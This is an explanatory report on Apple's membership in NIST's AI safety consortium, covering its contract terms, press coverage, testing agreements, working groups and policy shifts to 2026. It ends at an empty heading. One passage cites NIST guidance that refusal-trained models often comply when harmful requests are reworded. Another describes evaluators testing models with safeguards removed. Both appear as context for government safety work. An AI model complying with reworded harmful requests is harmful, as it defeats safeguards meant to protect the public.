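# Apple's membership in the NIST AI Safety Institute Consortium

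## What did Apple join in February 2024?

The AI Safety Institute Consortium is a group of companies, universities, civil society organisations and public bodies that work with the US government on ways to measure the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, runs it. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo announced the consortium on 8 February 2024 with more than 200 members, including Apple. The group has since become the NIST AI Consortium, and NIST still lists Apple as a member.

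The members joined a research project with a federal laboratory. Joining did not place them under a regulator or involve signing a safety pledge, although some press coverage at the time gave that impression.

### NIST and the 2023 executive order

Congress founded NIST in 1901 because American measurement lagged behind that of Britain and Germany, which hurt industry, according to NIST (2009). The agency still works on measurement science, developing reliable and comparable ways to measure things, and on the technical standards that depend on those measurements. Its work applies to atomic clocks, computer chips and electronic health records. It does not write binding rules for AI companies, and in testimony on AI in October 2023 it called itself a "non-regulatory agency".

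NIST had released its main document on AI, the AI Risk Management Framework, in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and helps organisations find and manage the risks of their AI systems. NIST conceded that applying it well would require better methods of evaluating those systems than existed at the time.

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that turned much of this into a timetable. In section 4.1 of the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, 270 days to deliver several things:

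- a companion to the Risk Management Framework for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content;
- a similar companion to an existing guide on secure software development;
- an initiative on benchmarks for AI capabilities that could cause harm, for instance in cybersecurity and biosecurity;
- guidelines for red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail or misbehave in order to find its weaknesses, and help in providing places to run such tests.

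A later section of the order added a report on how to label and detect AI-generated content.

Section 4.2, by contrast, required companies developing "dual-use foundation models" to report to the government on their training runs, how they protected the finished models, and red-team results. The term meant broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Whether a company had to report depended on what it built, so joining the consortium did not affect the requirement.

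Two days after the signing, the Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute in *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). The new institute, an office inside NIST, was to lead the government's work on AI safety, particularly the evaluation of the most advanced models. NIST opened the call for consortium members the next day.

Apple joined the consortium, a group of outside organisations that work with the AI Safety Institute. The institute is a government office with its own staff. Raimondo picked Elizabeth Kelly as its first director on 7 February 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. Kelly explained the relationship between the two bodies in July 2024 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which published the conversation as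 *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024). She said the consortium's members supplied expertise in fields such as health care and financial services, and helped to improve the institute's evaluations and guidance. She also said of the institute, "we're not a regulatory organization".

The consortium was also, at least in part, a way for NIST to borrow people and tools that its own budget might not cover. VentureBeat reported in its story on the launch that senators from both parties had asked in January 2024 for $10 million to set up the institute, but that it was unclear whether the money would come. Rumman Chowdhury, a former head of Twitter's machine learning ethics team, told the outlet that the institute was an "unfunded mandate". NIST had written in its call for members that it hoped to use the consortium's resources to meet the order's requirements.

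### From open call to member list

NIST published the formal invitation, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), on 2 November 2023 in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Any organisation could apply if it had expertise, products, data or models to contribute. NIST set out nine areas of work. Six closely follow the executive order: guidelines for industry, benchmarks for capabilities, secure development, testing environments, red-teaming, and the authentication of digital content. The other three are broader and cover workforce skills, how people make sense of AI, and the dependencies between the many parties who build and use a system.

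An applicant had to send a letter of interest, by web form, email or post. Besides an address and a point of contact, the letter had to cover:

1. the role or roles the organisation would play in the consortium;
2. the specific expertise it would bring;
3. the products, services, data or other technical capabilities it would use in the work.

NIST asked applicants to leave out proprietary information and warned that it would not treat anything they sent as proprietary. That presumably kept many letters general, especially those from companies that keep their plans secret. The notice describes no other way to join, so Apple must have sent a letter too.

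NIST said it would select participants from the complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis. Those selected had to sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), the contract between NIST and each member. Organizations legally barred from signing one could ask for a separate agreement. Work would begin once NIST had enough letters to cover the necessary skills, but no earlier than 4 December 2023.

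In its news release on the call, NIST (2023) asked for letters by 2 December and advertised a workshop on 17 November for organisations that wanted to know more. The Federal Register notice gave no closing date. NIST ultimately accepted letters until 15 January 2024. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023) reports that it received more than 600, but misprints the opening date for letters as November 2024. It is unclear when and why NIST extended the deadline.

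A place on the consortium's first member list is weak evidence that NIST had judged a company's AI to be safe, or had even looked at it. NIST received more than 600 letters and started the consortium with a little over 200 members, whom it "chose" from the larger number, according to Crouse (2024) in *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium*. But under the published rule, an early and complete letter counted for more than a strong safety record. NIST also kept the remaining applicants eligible, and membership had grown to 280 by Kelly's talk in July.

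Raimondo announced the consortium on 8 February 2024. The Commerce Department's press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety*, contains no company names but links to the full list. The department called the membership the largest collection of AI test and evaluation teams so far. Laurie Locascio, then NIST's director, described the consortium as a "critical pillar" of the institute in remarks that NIST published as *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Press Briefing*.

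A week later, the law firm Mintz noted in *Commerce Department Launches Cross-Sector Consortium on AI Safety* that NIST had not yet announced any concrete initiatives for the consortium. NIST first organised the consortium's work through five working groups.

### Apple's place on the list

NIST's inaugural member list is alphabetical and has 225 entries, one of them a duplicate. Apple is 18th. Five entries, including Stability AI and Thomson Reuters, are marked "Provisional Member", but Apple's is not. The list has no other distinctions between members, such as tiers, chairs or assigned subjects.

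The consortium included most of the large American AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, along with chip makers such as Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm. The big banks (JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup and Wells Fargo) were also members, as were the card networks Visa and Mastercard. Universities made up a sizeable share of the membership, including Carnegie Mellon, Princeton and Wichita State's aviation research institute. The civil society groups included the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the National Fair Housing Alliance and UnidosUS, a Latino civil rights organisation.

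A smaller group worked specifically on AI safety, including Apollo Research, the Center for AI Safety, Redwood Research, FAR AI and METR, which evaluates what advanced models can do. Crouse noted that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, was absent. Other members had little to do with building AI: the tractor maker Deere, the oil company BP, the seed company Beck's Superior Hybrids, the New York Public Library, and the technology offices of California and Kansas.

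Membership alone is weak evidence of what any one organisation intended, because members as varied as a bank, a library and a developer of frontier models had all answered the same three questions.

### How the press reported it

Reuters and Bloomberg both accurately presented Apple as one of many members. David Shepardson of Reuters listed it between Meta and Amazon (*US says leading AI companies join safety consortium to address risks*). Bloomberg's report, which Carrier Management (2024) reprinted, opened with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Google, and described Apple in the next sentence as "also on the list".

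Websites that specialise in Apple naturally made more of it, and several details went wrong.

The documented route into the consortium was an open call. 9to5Mac's headline, *Apple joins AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC) at request of White House*, implies a personal invitation, and AppleInsider wrote that Apple was taking part "at the behest of" the administration. Rappler reported that Raimondo told the audience at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 that the government would call on many of them to join, but she was appealing to industry and academia in general. Officials may have approached Apple privately, but neither 9to5Mac nor AppleInsider offers evidence that they did.

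AppleInsider added that Apple had signed on "after avoiding involvement in others". This overlooks Apple's involvement in the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and researchers together on the effects of AI. Fortune (2017) carried a statement from Tom Gruber, a senior figure in the development of Apple's voice assistant Siri, welcoming Apple's part in that group. The Partnership on AI was also a founding member of the NIST consortium.

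A more serious confusion arose because coverage of Apple's membership also described the executive order's demands. AppleInsider and 9to5Mac both listed the requirement that developers of the most powerful systems share safety test results with the government, and AppleMagazine's *Apple Aligns with Major Tech Giants in New US AI Safety Effort* did much the same. This reporting duty, in section 4.2 of the order, applied to any company whose models met the definition, whether or not it was a consortium member. A reader of this coverage could easily conclude that Apple had just agreed to hand over its test results.

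Directly after describing the consortium, 9to5Mac also described AI companies' promise to watermark generated images as an agreement "already" reached. Shepardson reported that the companies made that pledge the previous year, before the consortium existed. The pledge also differed from the work of consortium members, who were to help develop guidance and tools for authenticating content.

Appleosophy's headline, *Apple Pioneers AI Safety Standards*, made the boldest claim. NIST's documents don't give Apple a leading role, or any role different from that of other members. Crouse, writing for a general technology audience, made different errors: describing the institute as a joint public and private research group (which fits the consortium better), dating the institute's founding to 7 February 2024, and including NIST among the bodies that handle AI regulation.

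No statement by Apple about joining has turned up. AppleMagazine wrote that the company "has confirmed its participation" but quoted nobody. By contrast, Bloomberg quoted Nick Clegg of Meta and John Brennan of Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and Cisco published an endorsement of the consortium's mission by Nicole Isaac, the company's vice president for global public policy. The lack of a statement from Apple may mean little, since most of the 200-odd members also went unquoted, but it means Apple's reasons for joining can only be guessed at.

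### What Apple had announced by then

Apple had used machine learning in its products for years, most famously in Siri, but it had no generative AI product on the market. Jones (2023) wrote in *Tim Cook keeps giving the same answer about Apple's generative AI plans* that, as of November 2023, Apple had yet to launch a rival to ChatGPT or Google's Bard. On 1 February 2024, a week before Raimondo's announcement, chief executive Tim Cook told investors that Apple would share details of its AI work "later this year" but declined to be more specific. Axios (2024), in *Tim Cook says Apple will have AI news "later this year"*, called this Apple's most concrete hint so far.

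MacRumors' *Apple Joins US Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute Consortium* repeated unconfirmed reports of an internal model called "Ajax" with 200 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Even if that figure was right, it does not show whether Apple had to report to the government under section 4.2, because the interim threshold there was based on the number of operations used in training, not parameters. On the next quarterly earnings call, Cook was still promising an announcement in the weeks ahead, according to CRN's *Apple CEO Tim Cook Teases GenAI Product News Coming 'Soon'*.

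## What did membership require of Apple?

Apple had to sign a contract with NIST, contribute expertise to shared research and pay $1,000 a year. It did not have to hand over its models, test them with the government before release or meet any safety standard.

The contract was a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), which federal laboratories use for joint research with outside organisations. Under a CRADA, the laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but it cannot pay its partner. In the Federal Register (2023) notice that opened the consortium, NIST promised to make a template available to qualifying applicants. The template of December 2023 is the best evidence of what Apple agreed to, because Apple's signed copy has not turned up in public. Its staff list and list of contributions have not turned up either. NIST had good reason to keep the terms uniform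 across more than 200 members, but it may have agreed to changes in Apple's copy.

### Work, staff and money

Article 3.2 requires only "reasonable efforts" in the research. A company that took part in good faith would probably have met this standard even if it produced little of use.

In Article 3.3, each member names the staff who will take part and lists what it will contribute. Apple's entries would show, for instance, whether the company sent machine learning researchers or people from its policy office, and whether it offered data and software or only their time. In its *AI Consortium FAQs*, published in July 2026, NIST told members that their contracts must name everyone who takes part, even informally or for a short time. NIST should therefore have a list of Apple's participants, if there have been any.

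Article 3.5 of the agreement sets the annual fee of $1,000 and requires an intellectual contribution. The agreement ends on 15 January 2029. By then, a member that signed in February 2024 would owe $5,000 if payments fell due on the anniversary of signing, or $6,000 if one fell due in each calendar year, assuming the fee never changed. Either sum is trivial for Apple and affordable for most of the universities and non-profits on the list. The intellectual contribution was more demanding, since paying the fee was not enough.

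Under Article 3.6, each member is also expected to join at least one of the working groups, whose subjects included red-teaming and synthetic content. NIST kept final authority over the work under Articles 3.6 and 3.7. Apple could argue for a way of measuring AI systems that suited its own products, but it could not impose one or block one that a rival proposed. A document that NIST published after consulting the consortium is therefore poor evidence of Apple's views, since Apple may have supported it, opposed it or never read it.

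### Information, inventions and leaving

Unlike the application process, the contract has rules for proprietary information, in Articles 4.1 and 4.2. Federal law also forbids a laboratory from disclosing trade secrets it obtains from a partner under a CRADA. Even so, Apple would have been working alongside Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, and was presumably reluctant to discuss unreleased products in front of them.

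Article 4.5 bars members from disclosing results before NIST publishes them. This rule is in slight tension with NIST's promise, in its original FAQ, that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". The two are compatible if NIST eventually publishes everything, but until then outsiders depend on NIST to learn what the members have done. The rule also means that Apple's lack of publications about the consortium does not show that it was inactive.

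Article 4.6 excludes national security testing of specific models from the agreement. The consortium could work on general methods for measuring a dangerous capability, but the government needed another arrangement to test whether a particular company's model had that capability.

Article 5.1 places inventions from the joint research in the public domain. This is unusually generous to the public, since the law on CRADAs normally entitles the outside partner to an option on an exclusive licence for inventions made by the laboratory's staff. It makes sense for measurement methods, which are most useful when every laboratory can apply the same ones, but it also gave companies a reason to keep commercially valuable ideas out of the consortium.

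Article 6.2 lets a member withdraw on 30 days' notice, so the 2029 end date did not commit Apple to five years of work.

Article 7.5 of the contract provides a pre-approved statement for members to use in public. Members had some reason to be careful about saying more, which may partly explain why Apple said nothing. It cannot be the whole explanation, since executives at Cisco and Meta did comment on the consortium. Under the amended 2026 contract, NIST limits members to a set text, which includes the sentence "NIST does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium".

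### What the contract left out

That sentence matches the terms of the 2023 template. None of those terms required Apple to give NIST a model, delay a release until someone had tested the model, or reach a particular score on a safety test. In early 2024 the consortium was still working out how to do such tests, so it had no agreed standard to apply.

NIST asked for "expertise, products, data, and/or models", so members could volunteer a model but did not have to. Apple could have met its obligations with expertise alone.

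The CRADA is easy to confuse with three other arrangements between AI companies and the US government. Apple's position is different in each.

| Arrangement | What companies undertake | Apple's position |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium CRADA | Contribute to shared research on measurement | Member since February 2024 |
| Testing agreements | Give the government access to models for evaluation | Not named in NIST's announcements of August 2024 and May 2026 |
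| White House voluntary commitments | Test for safety, share information on risks, invest in cybersecurity, watermark AI content | Signed in July 2024 |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Set up internal controls, audits and board oversight | Did not sign |

### Testing agreements

Some readers of the 2024 coverage thought Apple had joined something like a testing agreement. The AI Safety Institute announced its first two testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the agreements set the terms for the institute's access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

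These agreements were memoranda of understanding, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described as not legally binding. The CRADA does bind its members, since NIST requires a signature from someone who can legally commit the organisation. Apple therefore signed the legally binding document, but OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to much more intrusive treatment.

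On 5 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as the institute has been called since June 2025, announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its earlier partnerships had by then gone through renegotiation to fit the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives some idea of what such an agreement involves:

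- CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that the developers had not released.
- Developers often supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so that evaluators could see what the underlying model was capable of.
- Evaluators from other parts of government could take part, and the agreements allowed for testing in classified settings.

Article 4.6 keeps this kind of work out of the consortium. Membership evidently did not give the government access to a company's models for testing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were all on the consortium's first member list, but each made a separate agreement before the government announced that it would test their models.

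Neither announcement names Apple. Apple and CAISI could have made a testing agreement without publicising it, but nothing in the consortium contract implies that they did.

On 12 January 2026, Apple and Google said in a joint statement, published by Google (2026), that the next generation of Apple Foundation Models would build on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. Apple Foundation Models power Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features, and the new ones are to help run a more personalised Siri. Google DeepMind has a testing agreement with CAISI, but that does not by itself show that CAISI tests Apple's models, even indirectly.

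The evidence does not show that CAISI has tested Siri. The joint statement contains nothing about government testing, and CAISI's announcement does not identify the models it has evaluated. Even if CAISI did test the Gemini model that Apple started from, Apple's version may behave differently, because further training and the instructions and filters a company adds can change how a model responds. Apple also said that Apple Intelligence would continue to run on Apple devices and on Private Cloud Compute, its server system, so the finished product runs in a different setting from Google's. A CAISI evaluation of Gemini would therefore not be a test of Siri, though it could still give Apple useful information about the capabilities its models start with, particularly in areas such as cybersecurity.

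### The voluntary commitments of July 2024

Apple made a broader promise about its own conduct five and a half months after joining the consortium. The White House announced on 26 July 2024 that Apple had signed the voluntary commitments 15 other companies had made the year before. GZERO Media's *Apple signs Joe Biden’s pledge* lists the first seven signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

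The commitments included safety testing, investment in cybersecurity, watermarking, and sharing information about safety risks with government, academics and civil society. AFP's *Apple agrees to abide by White House AI safeguards* (2024) noted that the testing included red-teaming. 9to5Mac had mentioned this pledge alongside the consortium in February, before Apple agreed to the pledge.

The CRADA required Apple to help with research into testing methods, while the commitments, on paper, went further by covering what a company did with its own systems. They were voluntary, though, and called for sharing information about risks rather than giving government evaluators the model itself. Apple could have kept the promise by red-teaming its models internally, so its signature does not show that the AI Safety Institute tested any of Apple's systems.

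### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Apple did not sign it. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.

The accord covers companies that train and deploy frontier models, and it calls for four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended), including for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensure that the models do not break into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator should assess it independently. A board committee should oversee all of this and make sure the company fixes any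 problems.

All of this goes well beyond the consortium contract, which doesn't cover how a member's board supervises its AI work. The accord overlaps with the consortium only in that its signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety. In the consortium, NIST convenes such discussions and makes the final decisions.

Mascellino wrote that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that the accord had no penalties or timeline when it was signed. According to Mascellino, the signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to write the measures into law, but committed to them regardless.

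Apple seems to have had no part in the White House lunch at which the companies agreed the accord. *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) lists 31 confirmed guests, none of them from Apple. Neither Tim Cook, by then Apple's chairman, nor John Ternus, his successor as chief executive, attended, according to BriefTea's *Apple was missing from Trump's White House AI meeting*, a summary of a CNBC report. An investor suggested to CNBC that Apple's focus on consumer AI rather than frontier models might explain its absence. That is plausible, particularly now that Apple builds on Google's models, but it is an outsider's guess.

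Apple's missing signature is weak evidence about its attitude to AI safety. Stan reported that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon went to the lunch, but neither company signed. Microsoft had agreed to government testing of its models less than five months earlier.

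## What did the working groups produce, and what is known of Apple's part?

The clearest results of the consortium's first two years are three pieces of work that members presented at a December 2024 meeting. NIST also published guidance on the working groups' subjects but did not credit the consortium with producing it. The public sources found do not show which group Apple joined, whom it sent or what it contributed.

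### The five working groups

The research plan in the membership contract divided the work among five groups, each with its own task:

- Generative AI risk management: a companion to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.
- Synthetic content: ways to label AI-generated material, detect it and trace where it came from.
- Capability evaluations: guidance and benchmarks for measuring what AI systems can do, especially where those abilities could cause harm.
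- Red-teaming: guidelines for developers who red-team their own models.
- Safety and security: guidelines for managing the risks of dual-use foundation models.

In slides from June 2024, NIST (2024) linked these groups to President Biden's executive order, which had given NIST much the same tasks. The overlap makes it hard to separate the consortium's work from NIST's own. The order gave NIST only until late July 2024 to deliver its main guidelines, less than six months after Raimondo announced the members, and NIST released drafts for public comment by the end of April.

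The contract called for Apple to join at least one working group. No list of each group's members has been found, so Apple's choice is unknown.

### The December 2024 meeting

Members had met only online until they gathered at the University of Maryland in December 2024, according to GW Engineering's *GW TAI Hosts Reception for U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium* (2025). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* dates the meeting to 7 December, but Werner (2024), in *BABL AI Senior Consultant Borhane Blili-Hamelin Participates in NIST's AI Safety Institute*, gives 3 December, which is probably right because it was a Tuesday and 7 December was a Saturday. Werner also describes the event as hybrid, so some members may have attended online.

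One presentation covered a voluntary template for organisations to report how they manage the risks of generative AI. It was designed to go with NIST's generative AI profile, the companion document that the executive order had requested. The profile describes 12 risks, including confidently stated false answers, leaks of personal data and help with making weapons, and suggests actions against each. Organisations can adapt the profile, so two companies could both follow it and do quite different things. A shared template would make their accounts easier to compare. It is unclear whether any member had filled one in by then.

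Another presentation dealt with the risk that people will use AI models to make chemical or biological weapons, and with how to measure that risk. The members divided the problem into three parts:

1. Capability assessment asks what a model can do.
2. Threat modelling asks who might misuse it, and what else they would need.
3. Evaluation methodology covers how to design tests that give trustworthy answers.

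A test of capability alone can mislead, because a model may answer difficult biology questions well and still be of limited use to an attacker who lacks materials, equipment or laboratory skill. NIST's profile reported in July 2024 that, in recent studies, language models had helped little more than a search engine with planning a biological attack. That finding applied to the models of the time. Newer models need new tests, so methods that evaluators can reuse are useful.

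Members also presented an assessment of safeguards against deliberate misuse, particularly for models that developers offer as a service. Users reach such a model through the developer's servers, so the developer can filter requests and answers. However, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) warned that a model trained to refuse harmful requests will often comply if the user rewords them, and that few techniques existed for checking whether safeguards work in real conditions.

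NIST described all this work as findings, takeaways and next steps, so it was probably still some way from a finished standard. Its account of the meeting does not name the presenters or their employers, so Apple may have helped with any of the three projects or none.

### Which NIST publications came from the consortium?

The generative AI profile is almost exactly what the research plan assigned to the group on generative AI risk management, so it seems the most likely product of a working group. NIST published it in July 2024 as NIST AI 600-1, part of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). In the acknowledgements, however, NIST thanks "the community", including the NIST Generative AI Public Working Group, a different body with a similar name, along with eight named NIST staff and guest researchers. The profile mentions the consortium only in a standard paragraph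 about NIST's work on AI.

NIST set up the public working group in June 2023, eight months before it announced the consortium's members. The group worked openly through a virtual workspace and concentrated on four subjects: governance, the origins of content, testing before deployment, and the disclosure of incidents. Those subjects shaped the actions the profile recommends. NIST also credited the public group with supporting its guidelines on evaluation and red-teaming, although the consortium had working groups on both topics. Some organisations may have belonged to both the public group and the consortium.

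It is less clear whether the consortium contributed to NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), numbered NIST AI 100-4. The report reviews techniques such as watermarks, which hide information in an image or text, and metadata, which records a file's history. The acknowledgements again thank "the community", along with ten named staff and guest researchers, but mention neither the consortium nor the public working group. "The community" could easily include consortium members. Apple would have had relevant expertise, since NIST expected most of these techniques to be years away from widespread use on mobile devices, but nothing in the acknowledgements connects the company to the report.

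NIST AI 800-1 covers the misuse of dual-use foundation models, so it overlaps with the working groups on evaluations, red-teaming and safety. The AI Safety Institute issued two drafts under its own name. The first, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, appeared in July 2024 and the second in January 2025. Neither draft lists acknowledgements in its table of contents. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* credits changes in the second draft to comments from more than 70 experts in industry, academia and civil society, and does not mention the consortium.

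There is some circumstantial evidence of a link. NIST released the second draft, which added a long appendix on chemical and biological misuse, about six weeks after consortium members presented their work on that subject. The institute may well have used those presentations, but it could equally have written the appendix from its own research and the public comments.

The second draft also suggests that companies other than model developers, including those that run app stores, watch for evidence of misuse and set terms of service to reduce it. Apple runs one of the largest app stores, so it had an obvious interest in this advice. Google did too, and there is no evidence that either company proposed it.

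Consortium members could also submit public comments, as anyone else could. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties group, described itself as an active member of the consortium at the start of its comments on the second draft. If NIST took up one of its suggestions, the idea could have come through those comments, a working group or both. The consortium probably influenced NIST's guidance, but this evidence does not justify calling any of the three publications the consortium's product.

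### How much NIST made public

FedScoop reported in *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* (2026) that the consortium's work had been difficult to track because NIST had not publicly shared records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

The complaint is too sweeping overall, but it is fair about the records an outsider would need to judge the consortium's work, such as minutes, attendance lists and working group reports. NIST had published the member list, the five areas of work, the consortium's goals (in the Federal Register) and a summary of the December 2024 meeting. That summary is one page long, too short to cover much of ten months' work by more than 290 organisations.

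In May 2026, NIST announced that it was "restarting" a chemical and biological security group from the consortium's earlier form, but it did not say when the group had stopped, who had belonged to it or what it had finished.

Records are lacking for all members, which largely explains why so little is known about Apple's part. NIST's publications would show little of even a very active company's work.

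### Apple's own trace

Apple is on the member lists of February 2024 and October 2026, but the lists do not show any activity in between.

In December 2023, NIST asked for public comments to help it carry out the executive order, and it published a list of those who replied. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI are on the list, but Apple is not named. Thirteen entries are anonymous, though a company of Apple's size would have had little reason to hide its name on a routine filing.

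Apple had joined the consortium by April 2024, but it is also missing from the lists of comments on two of the drafts NIST released that month. Amazon, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI commented on the generative AI profile. Adobe and Intel commented on the synthetic content report.

These absences may suggest that Apple was disengaged, but they don't prove it. Anthropic did not comment on the draft profile either, and four months later it agreed to let the AI Safety Institute test its models. Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are missing from the list for the synthetic content report. Large companies evidently chose which consultations to answer, and a company already talking to NIST through the consortium might have seen less need to comment.

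Apple may also have expressed its views through trade associations. It says on its public policy page that it belongs to associations that work on issues affecting it. Two technology associations, TechNet and the Information Technology Industry Council, answered NIST's request for information and commented on the draft profile. If Apple belonged to either, it could have helped shape those comments without being named.

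Lobbying disclosures add little about Apple's part in the consortium. In a consumer issues entry in one report filed with the U.S. Senate, Apple said it had provided information about its "artificial intelligence offerings including consumer protections". Apple listed the House and the Senate in that entry, but not NIST. Companies file these reports to disclose attempts to influence officials, so they would probably not need to report technical research with NIST's scientists. The entry therefore shows that Apple was discussing AI with Congress, but not whether it was also working with NIST.

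No Apple employee has turned up as a representative to the consortium or a speaker at its events, and no published contribution by Apple to its work has turned up either. Further evidence might come from a paper by Apple's researchers that acknowledges the consortium, or from NIST's own files. Those files should include the name of Apple's principal investigator, the person responsible for its part in the research. Someone could request them under the Freedom of Information Act, though NIST might withhold some because the law protects companies' confidential information.

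### Why Apple may have said nothing

The contract explains part of the silence. It barred members from disclosing results before NIST published them, so Apple could not have released a working group's findings on its own. It did not stop members from saying that they had joined, or from naming the people they sent, and many did both:

- The University of Maryland announced which two of its institutes would lead its part in the consortium.
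- A research group at the University of Illinois announced its membership through Newswise, a service that distributes press releases.
- A speaker biography on NIST's own website lists the consortium among the bodies on which Jessica Newman of the University of California, Berkeley, serves.
- BABL AI, a company that audits AI systems, named the consultant it sent to the December meeting and published his impressions.

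These members had more to gain from publicity than Apple did. A small auditing firm can advertise that it belongs to the same consortium as the largest AI companies, and a university can use its membership to attract students and grants. Apple gained little from being one of more than 200 names on a government list, and any statement would have invited questions about AI products it had not yet announced. Members that publicized their participation are also the easiest to find, so a handful of announcements is weak evidence of how most of the others behaved.

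Apple may also have done very little. The contract required only reasonable efforts, and a company could have paid its fee, attended a few online meetings and had nothing to announce. An active member that chose not to publicize its work would have left much the same public record. The lack of comments from Apple on NIST's drafts makes light involvement somewhat more likely, but this evidence is too indirect to be conclusive.

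Apple's silence will be even harder to interpret under the amended contract of 2026, because members may now describe their part only in NIST's approved wording. They may repost NIST's announcements on social media, but they must send any opinion article to NIST for clearance before publishing it.

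## What happened to the consortium and to Apple's place in it after 2025?

Apple is still a member of the consortium, according to the list NIST updated on 20 October 2026. President Trump has revoked the executive order behind the consortium's original tasks, NIST has revised the members' agreement twice, and the word "safety" was dropped from the consortium's name in May 2026.

### The revised agreement of March 2025

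Trump revoked Biden's order almost as soon as he returned to office in January 2025. Fortune (2025) pointed out that this did not undo the AI Safety Institute or cancel the members' contracts. On 23 January, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which called for a review of existing AI policies and a new plan within 180 days.

The institute's future looked doubtful for a while. It lost its director, and NIST was reportedly preparing to lay off 497 people, according to Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*. In February, Fortune called the institute "effectively done for", but noted that Howard Lutnick, the new Secretary of Commerce, had praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing.

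In early March, NIST sent consortium members an updated agreement. Biometric Update reported that NIST had told the institute's research partners to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. The earlier agreement had encouraged work on finding and correcting discriminatory behaviour in AI models, for instance by race, gender or age.

Apple presumably received the new text along with the other members, but it is not known whether it signed. The revision would have changed little inside the company, because the agreement covers only joint research with NIST and Apple could still test its own products for bias.

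The administration said it was removing "ideological bias" and "engineered social agendas" from AI. Critics feared that AI systems would become more likely to discriminate. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at consortium member Meta, called the administration's policy a "witch hunt in academia". He was criticizing the wider policy, not the members' agreement in particular.

Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, raised the concern that political priorities could now influence how NIST studies powerful AI systems, although the agency has long guarded its reputation as apolitical. This matters for the consortium's work on measurement because companies and governments will only adopt a shared test if they trust the people who designed it.

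### CAISI and the AI Action Plan

Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed in the name of national security. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign AI systems and oppose foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome.

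Carvao (2025) found Lutnick's statement somewhat contradictory because he promised both to free innovators from security standards and to hold their systems to such standards. The new tasks still overlapped heavily with the old institute's work on dangerous capabilities.

The statement does not mention the consortium, which kept the defunct institute's name for almost another year.

The AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, recommended that NIST convene the "NIST AI Consortium" to establish a new measurement science that would "promote the development of AI", as quoted in slides by NIST (2026). The White House was using the consortium's new name ten months before NIST adopted it. According to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, the recommendation was in a section on building an "evaluations ecosystem" in the United States.

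White House science adviser Michael Kratsios explained the reasoning a day later. According to FedScoop, he wanted NIST to go "back to basics", meaning standards and measurement science for AI models. Industry could then use those standards to run its own evaluations. The consortium had a clear place in the administration's plans because it had focused mainly on measurement from the start.

NIST was slow to act on the recommendation. Its March 2026 slides still listed a "re-envisioned" consortium among future work. They also reported more than 290 organisations under the consortium agreement.

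### The new name and the new wording

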